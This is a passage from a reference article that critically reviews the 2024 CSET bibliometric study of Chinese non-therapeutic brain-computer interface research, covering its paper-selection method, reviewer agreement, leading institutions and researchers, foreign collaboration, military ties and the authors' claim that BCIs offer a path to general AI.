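# The 2024 CSET study of China's non-therapeutic brain-computer interface research

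## What the study asked and how it chose its papers

A brain-computer interface (BCI) passes signals directly between a brain and a machine, without speech, movement or the senses. In the most common kind, sensors pick up brain activity, software works out what the user intends, and a device carries it out, for example by moving a cursor or closing a robotic hand. The term goes back to the early 1970s, according to GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress. In the 1980s researchers began building wearable devices that let people spell words by selecting letters on a screen, and in the late 1990s a person with total paralysis became the first to receive an implant. Specialists still do not agree on a definition, and some include devices that stimulate the brain as well as those that read it.

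Engineers classify BCIs by where the sensors are. A non-invasive BCI has them on the head, most often for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. An invasive BCI uses electrodes that a surgeon places inside the skull, and an interventional BCI uses electrodes that a doctor threads into the brain through a blood vessel. Implants give a stronger and more precise signal than caps and headbands, but they carry the risks of surgery, so trials have been open only to people with severe disabilities. Implants have only just reached the market. China's medical regulator approved NEO, an implant that helps people with impaired hands to grasp, in March 2026, and a Shanghai hospital performed the first commercial operation that July, as China Economic Net reported in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026).

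A restorative BCI returns or replaces a function lost to illness or injury, while an augmentative BCI improves the abilities of healthy people. The *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), a non-binding document from China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, uses these terms. American writers more often say "therapeutic" and "non-therapeutic", or call the second kind "cognitive enhancement".

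### The study and its authors

In March 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation, and the Department of War Studies at King's College London brought out a joint study of the augmentative side of Chinese work. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, asked whether Chinese laboratories are doing the research that Chinese scientists say they hope to do. Earlier CSET reports had gathered statements by those scientists about linking brains to computers in order to enhance cognition. The new study set out to check the statements against papers and patents, and to supply a method for tracking the field from then on. Its definition of a BCI is broad, taking in stimulation as well as recording, and it covers enhancement by any type of device. (The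 Chinese guidelines are narrower here: where they set out types of research, they treat augmentative BCIs as non-invasive only.)

Bibliometric analysis means studying a research field by counting and linking its publications, authors, institutions and citations. It needs people who can find the documents and people who can judge them, and the eight authors fall roughly into those two groups. William Hannas is CSET's lead analyst and used to be the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert for China open-source analysis. Huey-Meei Chang is CSET's senior China science and technology specialist. She has a degree in mathematical statistics from Taiwan, worked there as a data analyst at a biomedical institute, and taught Chinese-language document analysis at US government agencies for 12 years before joining CSET in 2019, according to her CSET staff profile, *Huey-Meei Chang*. Daniel Chou is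 a data scientist at CSET, and Vikram Venkatram is a research analyst there who works on biotechnology. Rishika Chauhan and John O'Callaghan, both at King's, work on international security and research security.

The other two, Jennifer Wang and Max Riesenhuber, were the expert reviewers who judged which papers and patents were relevant and classified them. Wang is a contractor who advises US government research programmes on neurotechnology and AI. Riesenhuber is a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown whose own research includes applications to augmented cognition. Each also wrote a signed assessment of Chinese work for the study; the rest of the text is not credited to individuals. Both know the subject well, but neither was an outsider to the project. Wang had coauthored *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), their first survey of some of this research.

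### What counted as relevant

Non-therapeutic BCI research is hard to isolate in a literature search because the technology began in medicine, and a method that helps a paralysed patient may serve a healthy user just as well. Wang gives the example of typing Chinese characters by brain signal, which offers patients with motor deficits a way to communicate and everyone else another way to operate a phone. The overlap is even clearer with decoding algorithms. Wang compares recording from outside the skull to "listening to a concert through walls", and software that makes the signal clearer helps any user. Hannas and colleagues concluded that excluding medical work from the search would also remove knowledge they needed to project where enhancement might go.

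The researchers also could not rely on simple keyword searches. A web search for "BCI" returned millions of results even when combined with "China", while unusual terms such as "mind uploading" returned a manageable number but missed useful material. For the web, they settled on pairing a general term with a focused one. Scientific papers posed another difficulty because their authors have no standard label for a device's purpose. In 2025, *An application-based taxonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, an article in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, was still proposing that the field name BCIs by their intended application.

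So the two reviewers had to decide whether each paper showed a "current or potential use" of BCIs to enhance cognition, rather than only to restore a function that a patient had lost. Because potential uses counted, a paper could pass even if its authors had only patients in mind, provided that a reviewer could see a use for healthy people. The study describes the test as a guideline that the reviewers had "internalized". It contains no coding manual with worked borderline cases, so a third neuroscientist who wanted to apply the same test would have only one sentence of guidance.

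The authors excluded military applications because, they reasoned, other specialists already study them and readers can infer military uses from general improvements in BCI design. They made some exceptions, such as drone control, because defence needs can drive technical advances. The exclusion applied only to topics, so papers by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology were kept.

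### From 1,562 papers to 663

The search for papers began in CSET's merged database of scholarly literature, which combines Web of Science, China National Knowledge Infrastructure and other collections. A query for "brain-computer interface" in English and Chinese returned 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China. Wang and Riesenhuber rated the papers independently, and both accepted 106 of them.

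The team then added 35 papers it had gathered separately, apparently foundational ones from its earlier reports, which made a starting list of 141. The next step, co-author expansion, largely determined the makeup of the corpus. It involved finding new papers through the co-authors and references of those already chosen. The team listed 76 "key authors" and looked for their other work from 2020 to 2023. This second round produced 473 candidates, of which the reviewers kept 370.

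For the third round, the team sorted those 370 papers by rating. One or both reviewers had rated 47 of them "high", and the team followed both the co-authors and the cited references of these papers. Both reviewers had approved another 214 without rating them "high", and the team followed only their authors. Just one reviewer had supported the remaining 109. The team kept these but did not use them to find other papers, which reduced the risk of adding more doubtful ones. In the fourth round, the team went back to the 30 most prominent authors to look for Chinese-language papers that the earlier searches had missed. Finally, the reviewers used the experience they had gained to reread the whole collection and removed 46 papers.

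| Step | Source of the papers | Candidates | Kept | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | Keyword search, 2020–2022 | 1,562 | 106 | 106 |
| Addition | Papers gathered separately | not stated | 35 | 141 |
| Round two | Other work by key authors | 473 | 370 | 511 |
| Round three | Co-authors and references from round two | 244 | 173 | 684 |
| Round four | Chinese-language work by 30 prominent authors | not stated | 25 | 709 |
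| Final review | The whole collection | 709 | 663 | 663 |

The team selected patents in fewer steps than papers. It searched a database of more than 82 million patents with the same keywords and counted a patent as Chinese if at least one inventor or owner gave a Chinese affiliation. The search returned 346 records, 114 of which remained after a check for relevance, bringing the total number of papers and patents to 777.

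CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research”*, a one-page summary, presents the method as detailed so that others can replicate it. Another team with access to the same databases could largely repeat the searches. The judgments about papers and patents would be harder to replicate, because the study includes neither a list of the 663 papers nor the two reviewers' ratings, and it gives no voting rule for round three or for the patents.

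### A change of rule between rounds

In an endnote, Hannas and colleagues compare the first two rounds. The reviewers rejected 93.2% of the papers from the keyword search but only 21.8% of those from co-author expansion. By this measure, following co-authors appears to be a much better way to find relevant work than searching for keywords.

The two percentages reflect different selection rules. In the first round, a paper needed approval from both reviewers. In the second, a paper was excluded only if both reviewers called it off-topic. This rule removed 103 papers (21.8%) and kept the 109 on which the reviewers disagreed.

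The following comparison is this reference's own recalculation from the published counts. Under the round-one rule, round two would have kept the 47 papers rated "high" and the 214 that both reviewers approved, or 261 out of 473. It would have rejected the other 212, or 45%. Co-author expansion still has a much higher pass rate than the keyword search, at about 55% against 7%. But the rejection rate roughly halves between the rounds, whereas the endnote's figures suggest that it falls by three quarters.

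(The correction cannot run the other way. To apply the lenient rule to round one, a reader would have to know how many of the 1,456 rejected papers had one reviewer's support, and the study does not give that number.)

Under the looser rule, between 63 and 109 of the final 663 papers (10% to 16%) entered in round two on one reviewer's vote. The range depends on how many of them were among the 46 papers that the final review removed, and it excludes any that entered the same way in round three. The second reviewer may have accepted some of these papers on the later reading.

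### How often the reviewers agreed

Hannas and colleagues do not report how often the two reviewers agreed, although researchers usually do when two people sort documents by judgment. In round two, both reviewers accepted 261 papers and both rejected 103, so by this reference's own estimate they agreed on 364 of 473, or 77%.

Raw agreement flatters reviewers, because two people who say yes to most of what they see will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this:

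$\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer accepted about half of the 109 disputed papers, and so about two thirds of all the papers. Two people accepting two thirds of papers at random would both accept a paper four times in nine and both reject it once in nine, so they would agree on five ninths of the papers, or 56%. The actual agreement was 21 percentage points higher, out of a possible 44, which gives a kappa of 0.48. If instead one reviewer accepted all 109 disputed papers and the other rejected them all, kappa is 0.51.

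Agreement could be lower than calculated above, because the 47 top papers are those that "one or both" reviewers rated high. The calculation assumes that where only one did so, the other at least found the paper relevant. If the other reviewer had rejected all 47, agreement would drop to 67% and kappa to between 0.30 and 0.37. The recalculated rejection rate for round two would then be 55%, not 45%. This worst case is probably not what happened, since the study describes the 109 separately as the papers that only one reviewer found relevant.

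A kappa of about 0.5 is usually considered moderate agreement. Wang and Riesenhuber were clearly not guessing, and most pairs of experts would disagree on how to apply a test as open as "potential use". But they disagreed on nearly one paper in four, in a batch that the search had already weighted towards relevant work. A different pair of neuroscientists would very likely have chosen a noticeably different set of papers, so the total of 663 is best treated as one of several defensible counts.

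### Starting from known authors

A low rejection rate shows that most of the papers a search found were relevant, but not how many relevant papers it missed. Missing relevant papers is the main weakness of co-author expansion.

Round two started from 76 key authors. Of these, 48 came from the team's own earlier research, and the other 28 were included because they had two or more papers in the starting list. Nearly two thirds were therefore people CSET already knew, many of them presumably from *China's Advanced AI Research*, the 2022 CSET report that provided the new study's first leads. Each round then led from those people to their collaborators. When the collection reached 709 papers, 568 of them, or four fifths, had come from the three expansion rounds and 106 from the keyword search.

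The keyword and co-author searches would both miss a materials laboratory that makes flexible electrodes, writes "neural interface" instead of "brain-computer interface", and has never published with anyone on the list. Its work would be included only if one of the 47 top papers cited it. If the laboratory's director were a key author, reviewers would see all of its recent work. The change of voting rule also favoured well-connected groups, because papers from the keyword search needed approval from both reviewers, while papers by key authors and their circle needed it from only one. Round four then added papers only for the 30 authors who were already most prominent. Any ranking of people or institutions by number of papers will therefore favour well-connected groups over equally productive ones without those connections.

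The bias also weakens one of the checks on the study's findings. Hannas and colleagues note that eight of ten BCI organisations named in an earlier CSET report reappear in the new corpus, and CSET says the new findings closely match data "mined independently" from online sources. But the search began from people and organisations in the earlier research, so much of that overlap was to be expected.

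The patents are a better check on the expansion, because the team found them by keyword alone. They belong to 26 institutions, all of which also appear in the collection of papers, so the expansion does not seem to have left large gaps at the level of whole universities. It may well have missed individual laboratories and small groups, which is tolerable in a directory of leading researchers but more serious in a description of the field. The team had used the same approach the year before in CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which also moved from expert selection to new searches based on the chosen papers.

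The study covers 2023 less thoroughly than other years. Its keyword search stopped at 2022, so the team found papers from 2023 by other means, chiefly through Georgetown's library, and the data include only part of that year. A drop in the count for 2023 is therefore not evidence that Chinese research slowed down. Most 2023 papers could be included only through an author or paper the team had already selected, so a laboratory that published its first BCI work that year had little chance of appearing in the study.

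## What the study found about Chinese researchers, institutions and their work

### Who publishes and who patents

Three universities produced about 30% of the corpus. Hannas and colleagues assigned each paper to its first author's institution, which gave Tianjin University 95 papers, Shanghai Jiao Tong University 55 and Tsinghua University 52. First authors named 280 institutions, which the team reduced to 129 by grouping departments under their parent bodies. The team did not group the parts of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research organisation. The academy's university (33 papers) and its Institute of Automation (19) are ranked separately, and several of its other institutes also appear in the corpus. Counted as one body, the academy would probably rank level with Tsinghua or above it.

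The order changes for patents. Six universities have both a paper count and at least three patents:

| University | Papers by first author | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin University | 95 | 6 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 55 | 4 |
| Tsinghua University | 52 | 15 |
| South China University of Technology | 22 | 26 |
| Zhejiang University | 18 | 7 |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 6 | 10 |

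Hannas and colleagues attribute South China's lead to its ties with Pazhou Lab, an AI laboratory that the Guangdong provincial government set up in 2020. The university's BCI group also has its own company, which gives it an obvious reason to patent. Tianjin's low count is harder to explain. A 2023 report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *TJU Researchers Make New World Record in Non-invasive brain-computer Interface System*, credits a laboratory there with the "world's largest and most comprehensive patent pool" in the field. That may be a boast, but the CSET team's keyword search could also have missed many patents.

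The corpus has 993 different authors, counting at most three per paper (usually the first, the corresponding and the last). Ming Dong, a vice president of Tianjin University, has the most papers, with 62. Lu Baoliang of Shanghai Jiao Tong has 40, Ming's colleague Xu Minpeng has 34 and Gao Xiaorong of Tsinghua has 33. The first author of a paper has usually done the work, while the last usually runs the laboratory. Ming is often the last author and Xu often the first, so Ming's total reflects the size of his organisation more than his own experiments. Of the 501 first authors, only ten have five or more papers.

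### What the main groups build

Tianjin's best-known products are spellers, which let a person type by looking at a screen. A P300 speller flashes the letters in a grid and picks the one whose flash triggers a change in brain voltage about 300 milliseconds later, as usually happens when people see something they were watching for. An SSVEP (steady-state visually evoked potential) speller makes each key flicker at its own rate and identifies the one the user is looking at, because the visual part of the brain responds at the same rate. The P300 speller was invented in the United States in 1988, and *A Synchronous Motor Imagery Based Neural Physiological Paradigm* credits it to Farwell and Donchin.

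In May 2023 Tianjin's Haihe Laboratory, a centre for brain-computer interaction that the university leads, showed a speller that combined both signals with a third. Science and Technology Daily reported that it had 216 keys and took 1.2 seconds per selection. Xu told the newspaper that systems worldwide had long had fewer than 80 commands, until his team passed 100 in 2019. The university has also developed a signal-processing chip, Brain Talker, with the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, and Xu directed an open-source software platform called MetaBCI.

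Gao's laboratory at Tsinghua was the first in China to build an SSVEP interface, and it is still trying to make such interfaces faster. In *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Ming, Pei and colleagues (2025) credit the latest gain in speed to EEG with more densely packed sensors. (The first author is Gege Ming of Tsinghua, not Ming Dong.) Two of Gao's coauthors on that paper, Chen Xiaogang and Wang Yijun, work at other institutes and have 14 and 7 papers, respectively, in the CSET corpus. A ranking by university doesn't show these collaborations between institutions.

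Lu Baoliang's group in Shanghai works on recognising emotions from brain signals. Lu also co-directs a centre that opened at Ruijin Hospital in 2020 to treat depression and other psychiatric illnesses. In 2022, CSET described the centre's plan to implant chips in patients' brains and use AI analysis to guide electrical stimulation. In 2021, the video game company miHoYo agreed to build a brain-interface laboratory with the hospital, and Lu founded an emotional health company.

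Li Yuanqing's group at South China University of Technology makes wearable devices. The abstract of a talk by Li, City University of Hong Kong's *Plenary Speech*, lists a brain-controlled computer mouse, a wheelchair, a "smart ward" for hospitals, products for training attention, and a meditation product that is supposed to improve sleep and prevent motion sickness. Li chairs the company behind them, South China Brain-Control, which began in 2019 as a joint venture with the Chinese AI firm iFlytek.

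Kang Xiaoyang at Fudan University, who specialises in implants and designs soft electrodes, has 24 papers in the corpus. Another Fudan team announced China's first wireless BCI chip for animals in 2021 and mounted it on the skulls of freely moving mice. Researchers at Zhejiang University were putting electrodes into monkeys by 2012, and the Institute of Automation has built a robot that inserts flexible electrodes into animals' brains. Implant research has advanced since the study. The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two men in different cities played chess from their beds through implants made by NeuroXess, a Shanghai company.

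### Two checks against other lists

Hannas and colleagues compared their results with two other lists of leading names. One, from CSET's 2022 report, had ten organisations working on BCIs or brain-inspired chips, and eight of them reappear in the new study. The authors do not name the eight, but the missing two are probably the start-up NeuraMatrix and the privately funded Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, since the new study covers both only in its section on companies. Two of the remaining eight belong to Tsinghua, and one of those is a centre known for a brain-inspired chip called Tianjic, not for BCIs. The authors therefore seem to have matched parent institutions, of which the eight organisations have seven. Tsinghua, Zhejiang and the Academy of Sciences would appear in almost any large sample of Chinese BCI research, and the search started largely from people CSET already knew. The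 overlap is therefore weak evidence that the search found the leading institutions.

The other list was of winners of the first Huanao Award, a Chinese prize for BCI research. The organisers gave 17 awards in Tianjin in July 2023, two of them for lifetime achievement. Of the 15 winners who were still working, 13 have papers to their name in the corpus, and the other two appear as less prominent coauthors. Nine of the 25 most frequent authors in the corpus won an award, by this reference's own count.

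The award is the better of the two checks because the team did not use it to choose papers, and it suggests that the search did not miss many famous researchers. But it is less independent than CSET's description of it as "China's own tally of leading researchers" implies. The Haihe Laboratory, where Ming Dong is executive director, is one of the two laboratories that confer the award. Xu Minpeng, who won in the category for younger scholars, is assistant to the laboratory's director. The corpus and the award may therefore both favour the same group of researchers in Tianjin.

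The award also covers all kinds of BCI research. Wang Yiwen won for work on an implanted BCI in primates, according to HKUST's *Prof. WANG Yiwen Won Distinguished Young Scholar Award*, and Zhao Guoguang won for clinical applications. Bin Hu, whose inventions include an EEG test for depression, won in the second round in February 2026, according to UAIS Lab's *Professor Bin Hu Winning the Distinguished Scholar Award*. The check therefore cannot show that the reviewers separated enhancement from medicine, because a collection of purely medical papers by well-known scientists could have passed it just as easily.

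### What the papers are about

Wang and Riesenhuber read part of the literature and then drew up 14 labels to classify all of it. Six describe the technique: EEG, brain implant, recording, stimulation, algorithm development and "other", which includes optical and magnetic scanning. Another six describe the application: communication, emotion detection, fatigue detection, cognitive state monitoring, hardware engineering and autonomous robot control. The last two are for ethics papers and reviews. The labels can overlap, so a study of an EEG speller counts under both "EEG" and "communication". The labels do not distinguish between research intended for patients and research intended for healthy people, and "autonomous robot control" includes both wheelchairs and drones.

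EEG dominates the results, as expected for a method that is cheap and requires no surgery. Far fewer papers involve implants. Many of the EEG papers are about spellers, which explains the high number of papers on communication. Many others have no particular application and try to extract a clearer signal from EEG, usually with machine learning. Hannas and colleagues interpret the volume of this work as a sign that the laboratories are determined to overcome the signal's poor quality.

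Hannas and colleagues describe the number of papers on emotion detection as remarkable compared with the BCI literature worldwide. Emotion-detection systems infer a user's mood from brain activity, without the user trying to send anything. *A survey on encoding and decoding technology of non-invasive brain-computer interface* calls a device of this type a passive BCI. The comparison with the worldwide literature is uneven, because the study's corpus contains only papers that a reviewer thought relevant to healthy users. That filter would exclude many papers on stroke rehabilitation but few on emotion detection, which alone would raise the share of emotion papers. Lu's 40 papers, from a group that specialises in the subject, would raise it further. Chinese laboratories may still be unusually interested in emotion, but showing this would require applying the same filter to papers from other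 countries.

### The two expert assessments

In her signed assessment, Wang concentrates on uses outside the clinic and sees "a strong push" in the papers towards practical devices for the general population. Her examples include cars that start braking when they detect the driver's intention to stop, monitors for tired drivers, brain-controlled games and household appliances, and digital companions that respond to an older person's mood. A few teams combined brain data from several people working on the same task to see whether the group could solve it more efficiently. Wang writes that typing Chinese characters by brain signal is still too slow for ordinary users, and that invasive devices face many obstacles before they are safe for humans. She also found nine papers on ethical issues such as privacy and informed consent.

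Her main example of success is a "world first" at Nankai University in 2023, when a macaque controlled a robotic arm. She suggests that the effort put into EEG analysis may have led to it. This is an odd example because, as she explains, the experiment used an interventional BCI, with electrodes inside a blood vessel in the animal's brain. Better software for scalp recordings was probably not the decisive part.

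Riesenhuber treats non-invasive and invasive work separately. For healthy people, he argues, the practical use of EEG is to read mental states, including attention, fatigue, mood and even deception, which takes far less data than controlling a machine. A monitor that only has to decide whether a pilot is alert can work with a crude signal, and it supplies information that would be hard to get otherwise. He calls emotion detection a "sweet spot" for the same reason. He considers projects to steer drones by brain signal "gimmicks at this point", because a healthy person can do the job much better by hand. He makes an exception for paralysed people, who do not have that option. Wang mentions the same research without this criticism, as an attempt to find better ways of controlling drones and swarms.

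Later evidence supports Riesenhuber's view on control. *Review of Non-invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Continuous Motor Control* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers had moved from controlling on-screen cursors to controlling wheelchairs, robotic arms and unmanned vehicles, but that many studies were still confined to specific tasks in controlled settings. Xu Minpeng and Ming Dong, who co-wrote the review, belong to the group with the most papers in the corpus.

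Riesenhuber is more optimistic than Wang about implants. He points out that Chinese teams are working on every stage at once, from electrode materials and recording chips to wireless transmission and machines that carry out the implantation, and concludes that minimally invasive devices able to record and stimulate at high bandwidth are "highly likely" in the near future. The Chinese implants that have since reached patients are consistent with the direction of his forecast but do not yet confirm it, because moving a chess piece or closing a hand takes much less bandwidth than he had in mind.

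### Is the research as good as American and British work?

The study's executive summary describes Chinese efforts as comparable in sophistication to those of the United States and the United Kingdom. This claim rests on the judgement of the two reviewers, not on measurement. They drew on the papers and their general knowledge of the field. The team did not collect American or British papers by the same method, or compare citations or device performance. Even the reviewers' signed assessments contain little direct comparison, and neither reviewer mentions Britain. Riesenhuber does note that Chinese teams are developing systems similar to Neuropixels, an electrode used in the United States that records from more than a thousand channels at once.

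Hannas and colleagues conclude that China's non-invasive research is on a par with that of other advanced countries, while its invasive research started later and "is approaching global standards". CSET's one-page summary is less careful and describes both as already "at the world-class level". The study's conclusions match what Xu Minpeng had told Chinese media a few years earlier, when he claimed world-class status for non-invasive work but admitted a gap in implants.

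One endnote cites a calculation by researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, that China overtook the United States in patent applications for implanted electrodes in 2015. The academy's head also leads the national BCI industry alliance, and a count of applications doesn't measure how well the electrodes work. The reviewers' judgement looks safe at least on spellers, since Chinese groups have published some of the largest and fastest systems in the world. On implants, it was a reasonable expert opinion about a field in which Chinese human trials had barely begun.

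### Foreign coauthors

About 84% of the papers have authors only from Chinese institutions. Scientists in the United States contributed to 50, those in the United Kingdom to 21 and those in Russia to 20. Andrzej Cichocki, who has several affiliations, accounts for all 20 Russian papers and also raised the totals for Poland and Japan. Hannas and colleagues note this in an endnote and call the Russian figure unrepresentative.

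They do not ask the same question about the American figure, although one frequent author, Tzyy-Ping Jung, has affiliations in both countries. Jung has 17 papers in the corpus, and the ranking of authors lists him under Tianjin University with a note that he is also at the University of California San Diego. San Diego is the most frequent American partner, with 16 papers, followed by the University of Washington with six. On a paper that gives both of Jung's affiliations, he could count as both a Chinese author and an American collaborator. The study does not show how many of the 16 San Diego papers are his. By this reference's own estimate, the US total without him could be as low as 34, if all 16 are his and none has another American coauthor.

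However, Jung's American post is substantive. His page at the Swartz Center for Computational Neuroscience in San Diego lists him as its associate director, while his position in Tianjin is an adjunct professorship. Xu Minpeng spent a year at a related institute in San Diego from 2014 to 2015. In 2023, Jung, Ming Dong and Xu were among the editors of a collection of articles, *The application of artificial intelligence in brain-computer interface and neural system rehabilitation*. The American papers therefore reflect real collaboration, but up to a third of them may depend on one person.

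Hannas and colleagues also conclude that China's open reliance on foreign partners is decreasing. In 2020, 25 of 135 papers (19%) had a foreign coauthor, and the share then fell slightly each year. This trend is weak evidence because the whole corpus has only about 106 such papers, Cichocki alone accounts for 20 of them, and the data for 2023 are incomplete.

Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of dependence on foreign help, because it counts only collaboration that led to joint papers. Wang Yiwen earned her doctorate in Florida, and Kang Xiaoyang learned to make soft electrodes in a Swiss laboratory. Li Xiaojian, who founded an implant company in Shenzhen, spent about eight years at American universities, and the founder of NeuroXess drew on his earlier work at Tufts University. Their later papers count as purely Chinese if all the authors are in China. A fall in joint papers could therefore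 mean that Chinese laboratories need less foreign help, or that they received it earlier.

### Ties to the military

Two of the ten most productive institutions have close links to defence. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, has 24 papers. Beijing Institute of Technology has 25 and is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of civilian universities that train staff and do research for the military and the arms industry. Four of the 50 papers with American coauthors involved one of the Seven Sons, according to the study's text. The total may be five, because the four include two from Beijing Institute of Technology, but a list on the next page shows three from that university.

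Hannas and colleagues raise the same concern about other universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong, which has nine American collaborations, has helped the military with cyber operations and runs joint research facilities with it. Zhejiang and Huazhong are affiliated with an AI laboratory whose oversight board includes the defence university. These ties are between large institutions and do not establish that anyone in the BCI laboratories works for the military. An American university deciding whether to collaborate would need to know about the particular laboratory.

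A corpus built from journals and patents also misses research that laboratories keep secret. Qiyuan Lab, an AI laboratory in Beijing led by a major general, has been hiring more BCI researchers since 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. Most of its staff do not mention their employer on recruitment sites, which the foundation takes as a hint that some of the work is sensitive.

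## The authors' case that brain-computer interfaces are a route to general AI

Hannas and colleagues describe BCI research as one of three paths that China is following towards general AI, meaning AI that can act competently across many kinds of task, including new ones. The most familiar path is machine learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data. Another is brain-inspired AI, in which scientists model the brain's structures and processes and build machines that work in the same way. The third would use BCIs to connect a machine to a person who can already think.

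### From the 2017 plan to hybrid intelligence

The authors base their reading on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017 with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, a 2021 article in the US National Defense University's journal PRISM, Hannas and Chang point out that two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory concern the brain. One is brain-like computing. The other, "hybrid enhanced intelligence", includes "brain-computer collaboration", but also cloud-connected robots and groups of people and machines working together. Hannas and Chang describe all this as a state programme for a "merger" of human and artificial intelligence.

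"Merger" is a strong translation of the Chinese word *hunhe*. CSET's 2022 report, *China's Advanced AI Research*, uses it when discussing the plan but translates the same word as "hybrid" when quoting a Chinese scientist. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program could be part of a hybrid system, whereas "merger" suggests that the two have become one. In their 2020 survey, *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas and colleagues wrote that China intends both a figurative merger, in which AI becomes easier for people to work with, and a literal one, in which human and artificial intelligence are no longer distinct. The passages they quote from the plan commit China to research on linking brains and computers, but do not specify how close the link should be or present it as the main route to general AI.

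A person using a computer today has to type or speak to it and then read or listen to the reply. The 2020 survey describes a BCI as a way to cut out this "middleware" and give the brain direct access to computing power. The link would have to read signals from the brain and write information back to it. The person would decide what to do, and the machine would contribute memory, calculation and knowledge. AI already helps to decode brain signals, so better AI would improve the link, and a better link would let the person make fuller use of AI.

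Hannas and colleagues describe a "hybrid intelligence", in which human intention drives an increasingly capable combination of human and machine. They write that over the longer term it could "snowball into a form of general intelligence". On this path, researchers don't have to work out how to give a machine its own goals and judgement, because a human supplies them.

The 2022 report defines general AI as AI that functions autonomously in unfamiliar circumstances, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. A hybrid that takes its intentions from a person does not meet this definition because it is not autonomous. It would be generally intelligent, but so is a person using a laptop. To count as a route to general AI, the BCI would have to help produce a machine that stays capable when the person disconnects, and the authors do not explain how that would happen. Otherwise it is better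 described as an alternative to general AI, which might matter just as much.

### How the idea developed

The 2020 survey used an earlier division of what it called AI-brain research, into brain-inspired AI, the mapping of the brain's connections, and BCIs. Hannas and colleagues found that the number of Chinese-language journal papers on BCIs had risen from 53 in 2010 to 112 in 2019, but they were cautious about what the technology could do. Signals recorded from the scalp were slow and ambiguous, implants were risky, and scientists did not understand the brain well enough to know which neurons to record from. The survey found no sign that a breakthrough to human-level AI was imminent.

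The authors also surveyed nearly 850 Chinese researchers, of whom 49 replied. About three quarters expected brain-inspired AI to lead to human-level AI someday. The authors did not ask the same question about BCIs, so the survey does not support the BCI path in particular.

In the 2021 article, Hannas and Chang gave BCIs a more definite role. They thought China was unlikely to reach human-level AI through brain-inspired research within five years. A blending of people and computers seemed plausible sooner, and they called it "a way station on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They worried that this blending could change human nature even if general AI never followed.

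The 2022 report listed five possible ways to build advanced AI. The last was to use BCIs so that humans and machines could achieve human goals together. The report gave two examples, nanoscale chips embedded in the body and the "offloading" of thought to a computer, and called both hypothetical. CSET derived the three areas of Chinese research that the 2024 study treats as paths to general AI from these five, and brain mapping now falls under brain-inspired AI.

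The 2022 report also named ten organisations as "pursuing general AI" through BCIs or brain-like chips, including the psychiatric centre at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. The authors had good evidence that the centre worked on BCIs, but they cite no statement in their description of it that it was trying to build general AI. They seem to have inferred that goal from its work on BCIs.

The 2024 study cites *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) for the machine-learning path and the 2020 survey for the BCI path. The claim that BCIs lead towards general AI therefore gained little detail between 2020 and 2024, although the evidence that Chinese laboratories were working on BCIs grew considerably.

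How much China spends on the BCI path is unknown. In July 2025 Hannas estimated that 30% to 40% of Chinese government spending on human-level AI might go to alternatives to large models (The Washington Times, 2025). He based this on the number of funding items he had seen in government documents, not on the amounts of money. The alternatives also include brain-inspired AI and a project in Wuhan to train AI through contact with the city's industry and commerce, so the BCI share could be small.

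### What Chinese scientists and companies have said

The authors rely heavily on statements of intent. They return most often to one by Ming Dong of Tianjin University, who said in a Chinese press profile in December 2019 that the future lay in "making AI a part of human beings", not in replacing them. He considered "a blend of human and computer without barriers" inevitable. Pan Gang, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, predicted "a new type of intelligence" that would combine a biological brain with a machine one and improve perception, thought and behaviour.

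Both quotations appear in the 2022 report's collection of Chinese expert views on general AI, but in them Ming and Pan discuss enhanced people without mentioning general AI. Several other scientists in the collection do name general AI as a goal. One of them, Shi Luping of Tsinghua University, was explaining why electronic neurons and synapses make it achievable, so his statement is about the brain-inspired path.

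Two companies have gone further than most scientists. NeuraMatrix, which came out of Tsinghua in 2019, wants to increase the cognitive power of people in general "by effectively merging human and artificial intelligence". NeuroXess, the Shanghai implant company, has talked of "twinning" the two, and its founder Tao Hu has predicted the "digitization of humans". These statements clearly express an aim of augmentation, but the study's sources for them include news of funding rounds, where start-ups have reason to sound ambitious. CSET also presented NeuraMatrix as an exception in 2022, noting that other Chinese BCI projects had the stated aim of relieving disability.

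In the 2024 study, Hannas and colleagues report that Gao Xiaorong of Tsinghua told a national BCI conference in July 2023 that BCIs would be the "venue for interacting with superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Their endnote translates his words as "The most important rein for holding this superintelligence in check."

In the context of the study, the word "venue" suggests that Gao welcomed the prospect of people and a superintelligence meeting through BCIs. In Gao's version, the BCI is a "rein", a means of control. The remark assumes that superintelligence will first come from somewhere else, presumably machine learning, and offers BCIs as a way for people to control it. This is still an argument for connecting healthy brains to computers, so it supports the study's claim about enhancement. But it is a safety argument, and it does not support the claim that BCIs are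 a route to general AI.

### Would a faster link be enough?

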